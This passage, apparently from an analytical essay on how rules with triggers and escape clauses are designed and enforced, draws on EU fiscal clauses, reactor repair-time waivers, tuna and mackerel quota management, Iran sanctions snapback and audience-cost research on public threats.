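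Outside models, the penalty for overriding a rule is rarely financial. In a later article, Lohmann describes it as an audience cost, the punishment a government expects from people who see it break a commitment. Some breaches damage an institution's credibility, while others go unpunished because nobody cares enough to object. A rule's writers can increase the penalty by making sure that the people who would object find out about a breach.

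### The EU's fiscal escape clauses

The EU has used two escape clauses from its deficit and debt limits. The general clause, added in 2011, let all governments depart from their planned budget adjustments in a severe downturn across the euro area or the EU, provided this did not endanger their finances in the medium term. On 20 March 2020, the European Commission proposed activating it, and finance ministers agreed three days later.

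The EU activated its fiscal escape clause without setting an end date. In 2021 the Commission said that the decision to end it would depend mainly on whether output had returned to its level at the end of 2019, and that it expected the clause to stop applying from 2023. Output had recovered by the end of 2021, but in May 2022 the Commission recommended keeping the clause for another year, citing the war in Ukraine and energy prices. Those were real problems, but the EU's economy grew by more than 3 per cent that year, which is hard to call a severe downturn. The clause lasted until the end of 2023. A reform in 2024 limited each activation to one year, although ministers can renew it.

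The national clause applies to one country at a time. The Council of the EU lists three conditions for using it: exceptional circumstances outside the government's control, a major impact on its public finances, and no danger to their sustainability in the medium term. The government applies, the Commission assesses the request, and the Council, made up of national ministers, decides and sets a time limit.

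In March 2025 the Commission invited every member state to use this clause for defence. The permitted excess must come from increased defence spending since a reference year and cannot exceed 1.5 per cent of GDP in any year through 2028, according to the text on EUR-Lex. Ministers approved the clause's use by 15 countries on 8 July 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Spain became the eighteenth in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Spain authorised to activate Stability and Growth Pact flexibility*. Italy applied in September, and the Commission backed its request within a month (Xinhua's *European Commission backs Italy's bid for defense, energy spending flexibility*, 2026). Ministers approved it in November.

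By then the clause also covered some energy spending, up to 0.3 per cent of GDP a year and 0.6 per cent in total, within the same overall cap. UA.News' *EU Council allows Italy extra defense and energy spending* reports that Italy's economy minister claimed Italy had initiated this change. If so, a government that wanted to spend more helped widen the exception before applying for it.

The terms are fairly precise. Adnkronos' *Ue, ok Ecofin a flessibilità Italia per la difesa e l'energia* reports that Italy's energy measures must date from after 28 February 2026, which prevents it from relabelling older plans, and that Italy must report to the Commission twice a year. The arrangements for afterwards are weaker. The extra spending will not count against Italy in the account that records departures from its agreed path. The Commission estimates that full use of the clause would leave Italy's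 2028 deficit 1.1 per cent of GDP higher than planned and its debt 1.3 per cent higher. Italy has promised to make the additional adjustment in its next budget plan.

*Europe's Defence Surge Will Squeeze Social Spending Once the Escape Clause Expires* (Heimberger, 2026) describes the rise in defence spending as structural, so the need for it will probably outlast the exception. Heimberger expects the pressure to cut spending to return in 2029, with social programmes most exposed. Governments will then have a strong reason to ask for an extension. The invitation to every country probably also made the clause easier to use, because no government had to stand out by applying.

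### Repair times at American reactors

An American reactor's licence lists the equipment that must work while the reactor is running, and how long the operator has to repair each item if it fails. Under the standard terms, an operator has 72 hours to repair one of two emergency diesel generators, but only two hours to get one working if both are out. Some licences allow longer for a single generator. If the time runs out, the operator must stop the reactor within six hours and bring it to a cold shutdown within 36. The NRC doesn't have to order this shutdown, whereas at Davis-Besse it would have had to issue an order.

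Sometimes a shutdown on schedule would do more harm than good. A spare part may be only a day away, and stopping a reactor strains equipment. The operator can then ask for "enforcement discretion", a written statement that the NRC will not enforce the limit for a stated period. The operator must explain what caused the problem, why it could not have applied for a licence amendment in time, and what precautions it will take. It must also show that a shutdown would bring no safety benefit. A separate provision covers severe weather and similar emergencies, when the public may need the electricity.

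NRC guidance also limits the added risk of reactor core damage to about 5 in 10 million for the whole extension. Suppose a broken generator raises the risk from 1 in 100,000 a year to 5 in 100,000. A three-day extension adds 4/100,000 × 3/365, or about 3.3 in 10 million, which is within the limit. A five-day extension adds 5.5 in 10 million, which exceeds it.

NRC staff can decide by telephone within hours, but the operator must then submit the request in writing and the NRC publishes its decision. The NRC can still penalise the operator for any violation that led to the fault, such as poor maintenance. It grants only a handful of these requests a year, across more than 90 reactors. Restraint only partly explains the low number. Amendments that lengthen the repair times have removed some of the need for requests, and operators may not ask when they expect a refusal.

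### The southern bluefin tuna procedure

The Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT), whose members include Japan, Australia and Indonesia, has followed a precommitted rule since 2011. Its members had disagreed about the state of the stock, how to assess it and how to turn scientific advice into a quota. They began work on a rule in 2002 but had to start again halfway through after discovering large unreported catches, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Case Studies of Harvest Strategies in Global Fisheries* (2016).

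In 2009, CCSBT members agreed that if no rule was ready by 2012, they would cut that year's quota to between 5,000 and 6,000 tonnes, from 9,449 tonnes at the time, unless a new stock assessment led them to decide otherwise (CCSBT's *Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011)). They adopted a rule in October 2011, but the scientific work was nearly finished, so the threat may not have made much difference. CCSBT's *Resolution on the Adoption of a Management Procedure* (2011) required members to base the quota on the rule unless they had information that the rule did not already use, so a government that disliked the result could not simply argue about the same data again.

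The current version, which has set quotas since 2021, uses three inputs:

- Young fish: scientists take tissue from two-year-old tuna, release them, and look for the same DNA in the next year's catch. In 2016 they sampled 2,952 fish and later found 20 of them among 15,389 caught. That implies a population of 2,952 × 15,389 / 20, or about 2.27 million two-year-olds.
- Catch rates: the average catch of Japanese longline boats for a given amount of fishing, over four years.
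- Adults: scientists search tissue samples for parents, offspring and half-siblings. The smaller the adult population, the more relatives they find.

The inputs combine as follows:

new quota = old quota × (1 + catch-rate term + adult term) × young-fish multiplier

While the catch-rate and young-fish inputs stay within a set range, the catch-rate term is zero and the young-fish multiplier is one, so neither changes the quota. The quota then applies for three years, and each change must be between 100 and 3,000 tonnes.

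CCSBT's *Total Allowable Catch and its Allocation* (2025) works through the rule for 2027 to 2029. The catch-rate index was 1.99, about 40 per cent above the top of its range. Multiplying that excess by a weight of 0.9 gave a catch-rate term of 0.361. The adult term was 0.008 and the young-fish multiplier was 1, so the formula produced a 37 per cent increase, or 7,633 tonnes. The cap limited the increase to 3,000 tonnes, which set the quota at 23,647 tonnes. The same cap would limit a cut to 3,000 tonnes, so the rule would respond slowly if the stock collapsed.

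Faster action must come through the escape clause, which covers "exceptional circumstances". Under CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure*, the scientific committee checks every year whether the data fall outside the range simulated when the rule was tested, whether inputs are missing and whether boats have caught too much. If it finds exceptional circumstances, it judges how serious they are and may recommend either more research alone or a different quota. If the danger is overfishing, the guidelines treat the rule's quota as a maximum. The members make the final decision. The document warns against using the clause for "tinkering" with the quota.

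The committee has found exceptional circumstances several times without recommending a change to the quota. Its 2025 finding was based on disruption to the genetic tagging programme. Its 2026 finding was based on an unusually high catch rate, which the committee thought posed little risk to the stock, according to CCSBT. Members did not adopt the next quota at their 2025 meeting, but in October 2026 they agreed on the recommended 23,647 tonnes, CCSBT announced.

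| Year | Stock, % of unfished level | Quota, tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | About 5 | 9,449 |
| 2020 | About 20 | 17,647 |
| 2023 | 23 | 17,647 |
| 2026 | 28 (range 21–37) | 20,647 |

The first two stock figures, from CCSBT's *Bali Procedure (2011-2020)*, measure spawning fish by weight, while the later ones measure their total capacity to reproduce. The recovery is still large, and scientists expect the stock to reach its target of 30 per cent by 2028, seven years early.

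Members have kept to the rule for 15 years, but it has never required them to cut the quota. They made a painful cut of about 20 per cent in 2009, before the rule existed, and the quota has risen or stayed level since. They did accept the cap when the formula alone would have allowed much more fishing, which is some evidence of restraint, but nobody knows whether they would accept a large cut.

The rule also has weak points. Its most influential input in 2025 was commercial catch rates, the same kind of data that misled scientists about northern cod. The tagging programme provides a check, but members did not fully fund it for 2025 and renewed its funding only for 2026. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that since 2021 members have been allowed to consider data from the sashimi market and tuna ranches before setting the quota. So far they have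 still used the rule's figure.

The exceptional-circumstances clause for Greenland halibut in the north-west Atlantic worked less well. Pew reported in 2016 that extreme results from two surveys had triggered it every year since 2011. If a clause applies every year, managers are no longer following the rule they tested. Either the tests covered too narrow a range of conditions or the surveys were too erratic to base the rule on.

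### The default and UN sanctions on Iran

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in a deal with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In return, Security Council Resolution 2231 lifted UN sanctions on Iran, but it included a procedure, which became known as snapback, that made them easy to restore. If a participant in the deal notified the council of "significant non-performance", the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the council voted to keep them lifted.

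Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution, so Russia or China could normally have blocked new sanctions on Iran. Under Resolution 2231, a permanent member that wanted the earlier sanctions back could instead veto a resolution to keep them suspended. The EU similarly reverses the default in some votes on deficit penalties.

The United States tried to use the procedure in 2020, two years after leaving the deal. Thirteen of the council's members objected, mostly because they no longer considered the United States a participant, and the council did not treat the sanctions as restored.

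France, Germany and the United Kingdom gave notice on 28 August 2025, citing Iran's stock of enriched uranium, among other breaches. They offered to delay the sanctions if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for the uranium and resumed talks with the United States. On 19 September a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted failed, with four votes in favour, nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. The sanctions returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. If the three European governments had needed a resolution to impose the sanctions, nine votes would have been just enough to pass it, but Russia or China could have vetoed it.

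Iran, Russia and China rejected the notice as invalid. They argued that the Europeans had broken their own commitments under the deal and had not followed its procedure for settling disputes. On 18 October 2025, Resolution 2231's original expiry date, the three countries declared that the resolution had ended. The EU and the United Kingdom restored their own sanctions, but Russia said it would not apply the UN sanctions.

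The default therefore determined which side needed to win a vote, but it could not make a government enforce sanctions it considered unlawful. The resolution also let a participant act on its own belief that Iran was in breach. An independent finding would have made the breach harder to dispute, but it would not have settled whether the Europeans were entitled to give notice. If a rule lets one party start the process, its writers should state exactly which party can do so and whether that party's own breaches disqualify it.

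### Drafting the exception

The escape clauses in the table differ most in when they end and what is due afterwards.

| Provision | Who decides | When it ends | What is due afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU general clause, 2020 | The Commission and national ministers | No date at first | A return to the ordinary rules |
| EU national clause for defence | National ministers, after the Commission's assessment | End of 2028, except for equipment already on order | Additional budget adjustment, in a later plan |
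| Reactor enforcement discretion | The regulator | After a stated period, often days | Repair or shutdown |
| Tuna exceptional circumstances | Members, on scientists' advice | A new review every year | Depends on the advice |

Drafters of the cod rule should start with the default. The rule could require boats to get a new permit each season, valid only once the scientific committee certified that the stock was above 100,000 tonnes. If nobody acted, the fishery would stay closed.

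The conditions for an exception should be facts that outsiders can check. "The survey net was torn" is better than "exceptional circumstances", which could describe almost any bad year for a fishing port. A general exception for unforeseen emergencies should be harder to use, and could require a two-thirds vote of parliament, for example.

The minister could apply for an exception, but a different body should grant it. An outside scientific panel should rule on requests after a failed survey, and parliament on requests during a war or a food shortage. The EU's clause relies on national ministers to check one another, which is a weaker safeguard because each may want the same favour later.

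Each exception should expire after one season, and renewing it should require a new application that meets the same conditions. The body that grants an exception should publish its reasons, the latest stock estimate and the expected effect of fishing on the stock before the boats sail. Critics can then compare that forecast with the next survey.

The exception should also state how the fleet will make up for the extra catch. The tuna commission, for example, required Indonesia to repay 91.3 tonnes a year until 2026 for catching more than its share. For cod, the ministry could deduct the extra catch from later quotas on a fixed schedule, and faster if the stock kept falling. If parliament or the panel grants exceptions in two seasons out of five, the law should require an outside review of the threshold, the survey and the terms of an override.

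## When the parties must enforce the trigger on one another

If three countries shared the cod stock, no single parliament could order a closure for all of them. Each government would have to keep its own boats in port and decide what to do if another country's boats sailed. Governments often forgive violations because punishing a neighbour damages trade and diplomacy, and by then the fish are already gone. A government that may want to break the rule next year also has a reason to be lenient now. Where governments vote on punishment, a large one may have enough votes and allies to block it.

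### When the threat of punishment is credible

Suppose four governments share a rule, and each year one of them, at random, has a strong reason to break it. If it does, it gains 6 and each of the others loses 4. If everyone expects severe punishment, nobody breaks the rule and each government scores 0. If nobody punishes, each government gains 6 in one year out of four and loses 4 in the other three, an average loss of 1.5 a year. Enforcement is therefore worth 1.5 a year to each of them.

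Now suppose one of them breaks the rule anyway. Punishing it costs each of the others 3, but if they let the breach pass, nobody will enforce the rule again. If q is the value a government puts on each year relative to the year before, punishment is worthwhile when

3 < 1.5 × q/(1 − q)

This holds if q is above two-thirds. With q at 0.9, the right-hand side is 13.5, so the threat is credible.

The threat stops being credible if the offender is large enough to retaliate, for instance with tariffs that raise the cost of punishing it to 15. A government also won't punish if it expects to be tempted itself in half of all years. Without enforcement, it would gain 6 in those years and lose 4 in the others, so it would be better off by an average of 1 a year if the rule collapsed.

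In practice, one pardon rarely ends all enforcement, so governments lose less by forgiving than the example assumes. Punishing also hurts the punisher, so each government would prefer to leave it to the others. After a breach, all of them may gain by agreeing to start afresh. The economists Joseph Farrell and Eric Maskin analysed this problem in 1989. One solution is a punishment that benefits the punishers. If they can divide the offender's fishing quota among themselves, they have much less reason to forgive.

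### The Stability and Growth Pact

EU governments adopted the pact, with its 3 per cent deficit limit, in 1997, largely at Germany's insistence. The Council of the EU's *Excessive deficit procedure* describes the current steps. When a deficit exceeds the limit, the European Commission reports on it, and national finance ministers decide whether it is excessive. If so, they recommend a correction and set a deadline. If the government does too little, they can impose sanctions, which for euro-area countries include fines. A government cannot vote on its own case.

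By 2003 both France and Germany had exceeded the limit. The Commission proposed giving them formal notice to cut their deficits, the last step before sanctions. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each held 10 of the 60 votes on the other's, and 21 votes were enough to block the proposal.

The proposals failed on 25 November. Ministers instead passed a weaker resolution that welcomed both countries' promises to bring their deficits below 3 per cent in 2005 and suspended the procedures in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *ECJ overturns Council suspension of deficit proceedings against Germany and France*.

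The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice, which on 13 July 2004 annulled their suspension of the deficit procedure against France and Germany. Agence Europe's *Court cancels text suspending excessive deficit procedure against Germany and France* (2004) reports that the Court held that ministers could not replace the treaty's rules with an "alternative procedure". But the Court refused to consider the Commission's complaint that ministers had failed to adopt its proposals, ruling it inadmissible. King (2004), in *Commission go-slow over budget deficits*, observed that this seemed to leave ministers free to ignore such proposals. They could still let a case stall for lack of a majority, though they could not formally suspend it.

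In 2005 the governments loosened the pact. Before then, a recession excused a deficit above 3 per cent only if it was severe, which generally meant that output fell by at least 2 per cent in a year. After the reform, any fall in output could count, ministers had to consider a longer list of other factors, and offenders could get more time to correct their deficits.

After the euro crisis the EU tightened the rules again and reversed the voting rule for fines. Since 2011 a fine recommended by the Commission takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it. That majority is now at least 55 per cent of the governments voting, representing at least 65 per cent of their combined population. A large country and a few allies could once block a sanction by withholding their votes, but now the offender's allies have to assemble a qualified majority to block a fine.

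In July 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not taken effective action on their deficits. The EU then considered fining them but reduced the fines to zero, according to UA.News' *European Commission threatens Bulgaria with €23m fine*. The Commission had recommended zero. The reversed vote did not help those who wanted a penalty, because a lenient recommendation also takes effect unless a majority rejects it. The 2011 reform had moved much of the power to forgive from the ministers to the Commission. The Commission also treated large countries differently. In May 2016 its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said France had received leeway "because it is France".

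Ten procedures were open in July 2026, against Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Finland, France, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Romania and Slovakia. On 24 November the Commission put eight of them on hold and asked ministers to find that Bulgaria and Hungary had not taken effective action (The Brussels Times' *EU forecasts sharp fiscal challenges by 2027, urges action on skills shortages*). Bulgaria joined the euro in January, so it could be fined. Hungary is outside the euro, so it could not be fined but could lose EU funding.

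Fakti.bg's *EC requests a sanction of up to €25 million for Bulgaria* reports that Bulgaria's net public spending will grow by 10.7 per cent in 2026, against a limit of 4.2 per cent. Ministers are due to take up the case on 11 December. If they agree that Bulgaria has done too little, the Commission must recommend a fine within 20 days.

As of late November 2026, the EU had never fined a country for its deficit, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission sets up debt-and-deficit talks with Belgium for next Spring* (2026). It did fine Spain in 2015 and Austria in 2018, but for misreported regional accounts. Probably few other governments expected to face the same charge, which would have made those fines easier to approve.

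Bulgaria's prime minister, Rumen Radev, calls the proposed fine unfair because other countries are also failing to reduce their deficits (The Sofia Globe's *PM Radev says EC’s proposal that Bulgaria be fined over excessive deficit* (2026)). Bulgaria's forecast deficit for 2026 is 5 per cent of GDP, and France's was 5.1 per cent in 2025. But since 2024 the EU's deficit procedure has relied mainly on agreed limits to spending growth, and Bulgaria has far exceeded its limit. Even so, fining Bulgaria would be weak evidence of whether ministers would fine France.

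The fine would also be small. BNT's *European Commission Recommended that Bulgaria Be Fined for Non-Compliance* quotes the economy commissioner as saying it could reach 0.02 per cent of GDP, although the Council gives a ceiling of 0.05 per cent, payable every six months. Bulgaria's excess spending is 2.3 per cent of GDP, more than a hundred times the lower figure. A small fine is easier for ministers to approve but gives a government little reason to change its budget, so losing EU funds may be the bigger threat.

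### Mackerel in the north-east Atlantic

Mackerel swim through the waters of the EU, the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland, the Faroe Islands and Greenland, which are known as the coastal states. Russian boats also catch them in international waters. In 2008 the EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands agreed on a long-term plan for setting the total catch, but the fish were already spreading north-west. ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025) shows Iceland's catch rising from 363 tonnes in 2005 to 112,286 in 2008. The Faroese catch then rose from 14,062 tonnes in 2009 to 122,050 in 2011.

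The governments have not agreed on a full set of quotas since 2010. Each has announced its own, and every year up to 2025 the total exceeded the catch that scientists advised.

| Year | Advised maximum, tonnes | Sum of declared quotas | Catch | Catch above advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 572,000 | 885,000 | 877,420 | 53% |
| 2014 | 1,011,000 | 1,392,000 | 1,401,766 | 39% |
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 | 86% |
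| 2019 | 770,358 | 864,000 | 838,441 | 9% |
| 2023 | 782,066 | 1,188,265 | 1,056,526 | 35% |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) | 31% |

The total catch stayed fairly close to the sum of the quotas, so the main problem was that the governments claimed shares adding up to more than 100%, not that boats ignored their governments. A government that cut its quota alone would have left more fish for its rivals and might have weakened its claim to a future share, since negotiators often base shares on past catches.

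By 2025 the spawning stock had fallen to 2.74 million tonnes, below its limit of 3.07 million. ICES advised a maximum catch of 174,357 tonnes for 2026, 77 per cent less than boats were expected to take in 2025. Even that catch would give the stock only a 50 per cent chance of recovering to its limit by 2027. Part of the reduction came from a new method of assessing the stock, which opponents of the cut could dispute.

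On 15 December 2025 the United Kingdom, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a total of 299,010 tonnes, 71 per cent above the advice. They could point to an alternative ICES scenario with that total, under which the risk of the stock being below its limit in 2027 rose from 50 to 57 per cent. According to the agreement in the Scottish Government's *Management of shared fish stocks*, the four allocated themselves 79.45 per cent of the total, or about 237,600 tonnes, which was more than the advised catch for all parties. The EU based its provisional quota on 90 per cent of the advice, as Baird Maritime's *Europeche slams new EU mackerel agreement for rewarding overfishing* reports. Russia set itself a quota of 67,548 tonnes. Together, its quota and the four countries' shares exceeded the agreed total, even without the EU's and Greenland's quotas.

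The coastal states failed to agree on shares in March 2026. In October all six accepted a total of 352,938 tonnes for 2027, in line with new ICES advice, but again could not agree on how to divide it (Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*). Jonassen (2026) explains in *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles* that the advice rose because the spawning stock was back above its limit. The advised catch was now 18 per cent higher than the total that the four countries had chosen for 2026, which made the advice easier to follow. Without agreed shares, national quotas could still add up to more than the agreed total.

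### What has made peers enforce

The mackerel countries did act against Russia. In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which manages fishing in international waters, capped Russia's mackerel catch there at 1,495 tonnes. Perishable News' *The European Commission Welcomes NEAFC Measures on Mackerel* (2026) reports that they also barred their own vessels from refuelling or taking fish from Russian boats that exceeded the cap. Russia objected, but the measures took effect on 28 August. The EU had already refused port access to some vessels that summer, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown*.

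Russia was an unusually easy target. The EU and the United Kingdom were already sanctioning it over the war in Ukraine, and the other parties could catch any mackerel that Russian boats left. Four of the parties that imposed the cap were fishing under a total far above the advice. The Faroe Islands have granted Russia 4,959 tonnes of mackerel for 2027 in a wider exchange that gives Faroese boats cod and haddock (Local.fo's *Faroese Barents Sea catch quotas to rise in 2027*).

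Southern bluefin tuna is a better example. In 2006 an independent review of Japanese market records indicated that Japan's boats had been catching far more than their quota for years. Japan disputed the findings but accepted a cut in its annual quota from 6,065 tonnes to 3,000 for at least five years. The tuna commission had only a handful of members, and fish sold at auction leave records that outsiders can check. The other members also gained from the punishment, because Japan bore most of the reduction the stock needed.

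Some commissions make such deductions routine. Under a 1996 recommendation, the Atlantic tuna commission can deduct at least 125 per cent of a repeated excess from a member's later bluefin or swordfish quota. If it deducted only the excess, a member could catch fish early without losing any quota overall. The four-country mackerel deal allows this, since each party may let its boats exceed their quota by up to 10 per cent and deduct the same amount the next year.

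Pressure from buyers has had less visible effect on mackerel. The Marine Stewardship Council, whose label marks fish as sustainable, suspended certification in 2019. The excess over scientific advice grew from 9 per cent that year to 35 per cent in 2023. A group of processors and retailers later warned that its members might buy other fish if management had not improved by April 2026 (*North East Atlantic mackerel stock reaches its lowest level, industry concerned*). The four-country deal came four months before that deadline, so the warning may have helped, but the state of the stock was also urgent by then.

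Small groups find it easier to enforce rules on one another. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that local users had managed successfully for generations. These users typically had monitors who answered to them, and penalties that started small and rose with repeated offences. Neighbours who meet every day can watch one another with less effort than governments can. But governments can copy part of the arrangement by sharing catch data and fixing a scale of penalties before anyone knows who will offend first.

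Automatic deductions also require agreed shares, which the mackerel countries still lack, and an offender that wants to stay in the agreement. Under the four-country deal, any party can leave after 2028 with 12 months' notice. A government facing a large deduction would then compare the fish it owed with what it expected to catch outside the deal.

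## Making the trigger public

If the parties to a rule won't enforce it on one another, voters might. A minister who publicly promises to close the cod fishery and then keeps it open may lose support at the next election. That loss is an audience cost, and most of the evidence about it comes from threats of war.

### The theory and the first experiment

Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) models an international crisis as a contest of endurance. At each moment a leader can attack, back down or escalate, and backing down does the leader more political harm the longer the public confrontation continues. Leaders who don't want to fight will therefore hesitate to make public threats, so a threat is some evidence that the leader who makes it is willing to fight. A leader can also become locked in, when backing down would be worse for them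 than a war that was not worth fighting at the start. A public trigger relies on this lock-in, because it is meant to make an override worse for the official than the response would be.

Audience costs are hard to observe because leaders who expect a heavy penalty for bluffing will avoid it, so the heaviest penalties may never appear in the historical record. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, avoided this problem with a survey experiment. American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president had said the United States would stay out, and it did. Others read that the president had threatened force but did nothing when the invasion continued. Tomz randomly varied other details, such as the invader's motive and military strength.

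The president who made the empty threat did worse by 16 percentage points, although the United States stayed out of the war in both versions. When Tomz asked people why they disapproved, 72 per cent cited the president saying one thing and doing another. The president did not fully control the size of the penalty. Trager and Vavreck (2011), in *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, point out that in Tomz's results backing down after the fighting had begun measurably increased the penalty, but a show of force before the fighting did not.

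### What people are punishing

A president who makes an empty threat, unlike one who stays out, has both threatened war and failed to follow through. Kertzer and Brutger (2016), in *Decomposing Audience Costs*, argue that some people punish the president for breaking a promise and others for threatening war at all, a penalty they call a belligerence cost. Keeping a promise will not satisfy people who dislike the promise itself.

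Levy, McKoy and colleagues, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* (2015), also tested consistency in the reverse case, where a president promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. They recruited 2,226 Americans online in 2014 and told some that the president had changed course because of new information.

| What the president said | What the president did | Approval with no reason given | Approval when citing new information |
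|---|---|---|---|
| The United States will stay out | Stayed out | 51% | |
| The United States will stay out | Sent troops | 41% | 51% |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | Sent troops | 53% | |
| The United States will send troops if the attack continues | Did not send troops | 29% | 65% |

Breaking the threat lowered approval by 22 points, and breaking the promise to stay out lowered it by 12. Respondents approved of a president who threatened and fought about as much as one who stayed out, so on average they did not object to the threat itself. Hawks who like threats and doves who dislike them can offset each other in that average, and Kertzer and Brutger found that the pattern varied considerably with the leader's constituency.

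The penalty for breaking a promise of restraint is less certain. *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), a preprint that repeated the experiment in 2021, again found a penalty for abandoning a threat, but none for joining a war after promising to stay out. Levy and colleagues suggest that the wording may matter, because the threat stated exactly what would set it off, while people could read the promise to stay out as temporary. If so, a trigger with a stated threshold should be harder to abandon quietly than a general promise of restraint.

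The last column matters most for overrides. Respondents in this version read that the president had abandoned a threat because of new information and that military experts agreed with the decision. They rated him more highly than a president who had never made the threat. A follow-up survey tested new information and expert agreement separately and found that each reduced the penalty for backing down. A minister who wants to keep a fishery open can always claim to have new information, so it matters a great deal whether the scientific committee publicly agrees.

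Other researchers doubt that people mainly care about consistency. Nomikos and Sambanis (2019), in *What is the mechanism underlying audience costs?*, attribute most of the penalty to a belief that the leader is incompetent for failing to get the result people wanted. *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don’t Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy* (2019), a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, describes an experiment in which Americans also disapproved of foreign leaders who backed down, a reaction that concern for their own country's reputation can hardly explain.

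*Promises or Policies?* (Chaudoin 2012) studied trade agreements, which resemble the promises in a fishery or a budget more closely than war does. In the published version, people who already had strong views on trade cared little whether a policy broke an agreement, which mattered mainly to people without such views. The groups that a mandated response would hurt usually have very strong views, so publicity is unlikely to win them over.

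### The historical record

In *The Cost of Empty Threats*, Snyder and Borghard (2011) looked for audience costs in crises since 1945 and found hardly any. Leaders seldom commit themselves clearly. They warn of grave consequences without saying which ones, so they can later argue that the opponent's action was not the kind they meant, or that some milder measure fulfilled the threat. Voters care more about whether the policy is sensible than whether it matches what the leader said. Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed the use of force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat. When the public did punish a leader, it had usually wanted a hard line before anyone made a threat.

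They also doubt that opponents notice audience costs. Khrushchev seems to have largely ignored Kennedy's domestic position during the Cuban missile crisis. Ordinary people may understand these costs better. Takei, Moon and Imada (2026), in *Audience costs in the eyes of an adversary*, gave 1,404 Americans a story about a foreign leader who threatened an American base and then did nothing. Their estimate of the leader's approval at home was 28.6 points lower than that of people who read about a leader who made no threat. The difference was about the same for dictators and elected leaders.

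Snyder and Borghard studied threats made during a crisis and explicitly excluded commitments made well in advance, which triggers usually are. A well-written trigger also lacks the vagueness that let most of the leaders they studied back out. But their finding that voters care more about the policy than about whether a leader kept a promise probably applies to triggers as well.

### The red line in Syria

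On 20 August 2012 President Obama told reporters that "a red line" for the United States in Syria's civil war would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that this would change his calculus. He gave an indicator and a very loose threshold, but did not say how the United States would respond.

In June 2013 the White House concluded that Syrian forces had used chemical weapons several times on a small scale, and responded by promising the rebels more support. On 21 August, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. The American government estimated that 1,429 people died, though other estimates were much lower. Obama decided to order air strikes, but on 31 August, two days after the British parliament voted against joining them, he said he would first ask Congress for approval. A Senate committee voted in favour by 10 to 7, but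 press tallies of likely votes suggested that the House would refuse.

The full Congress never voted. Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, and agreed on terms with the United States on 14 September. By June 2014 Syria had handed over all the roughly 1,300 tonnes it had declared. It had not declared everything, and a sarin attack in April 2017 killed more than 80 people. President Trump, who had urged Obama not to strike in 2013, ordered a missile attack within days.

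Public opinion moved against the strikes as they became likely. In April 2013 a Pew Research Center poll found that, if Syria's use of chemical weapons were confirmed, 45 per cent of Americans would favour military action and 31 per cent would oppose it. When Pew asked about air strikes just after the August attack, 29 per cent were in favour and 48 per cent against. A week later opposition had reached 63 per cent. The questions were worded differently, but the public seems to have changed its mind much like a minister who signs a closure rule a year ahead and regrets it when the closure is due.

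After the deal, 67 per cent of the public approved of Obama's decision to delay the strikes and try diplomacy, even though it broke his public promise. Just over half disapproved of his handling of Syria in general, but his overall approval hardly changed between August and September.

This supports Snyder and Borghard, though it is an imperfect test. Obama could not run for president again, so he had less to fear from voters. He could also argue that disarmament achieved more than bombing would have, and the threat of strikes probably helped bring the disarmament about.

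### New York's schools

In the summer of 2020 Mayor Bill de Blasio promised that New York City would close its school buildings if the city's seven-day average of positive coronavirus tests reached 3 per cent. The city published the figure daily, so parents and teachers could watch it rise that autumn. The teachers' union, which had threatened to strike over safety, had a strong interest in the promise.

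The average reached 3 per cent on 18 November, and the school buildings closed the next day. The city had excuses to keep them open. The state calculated the city's rate at about 2.5 per cent and had a much higher threshold for closing schools. Tests in the schools were finding infections in only about 0.2 per cent of pupils and staff. De Blasio said the city had set a clear standard and had to stick to it.

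Publicity had helped to secure the closure, but it also drew attention to the disruption. Some 300,000 children had been attending in person. Their parents could see that restaurants and gyms, which the state controlled, were still open, and many protested. On 29 November, with the average at nearly 4 per cent, de Blasio announced that primary schools would reopen on 7 December and dropped the 3 per cent threshold. Instead, the city would test a fifth of the people in each school every week and close only the schools where it found outbreaks. Middle and high schools stayed closed until the following year.

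The new indicator was better because it measured infection in schools. But de Blasio replaced the old one only after it had triggered a closure that he and many parents disliked. He had known about the low infection rates in schools before 18 November and could have changed the rule then. Changing it when the average was 2.9 per cent would have looked like an evasion, so his public promise probably led him to go through with a closure he had reason to doubt. Like Obama, he could not run again, and there is little sign that dropping the threshold reduced his support.

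### When publicity protects a trigger

Voters can punish an override only if they know that the indicator has crossed the threshold. Slantchev (2006), in *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, models how citizens learn about a policy from opposition politicians and the media, either of which may mislead them. Potter and Baum (2010), in *Democratic Peace, Domestic Audience Costs, and Political Communication*, argue that audience costs require a free press. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War*, estimate these costs from real disputes and also find that press freedom matters. New Yorkers could look up the test figures themselves, but few Americans could have judged whether the certifications about Pakistan's bomb were true.

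People also need to know what the promise was, which was harder under Germany's emergency brake because each state had its own version.

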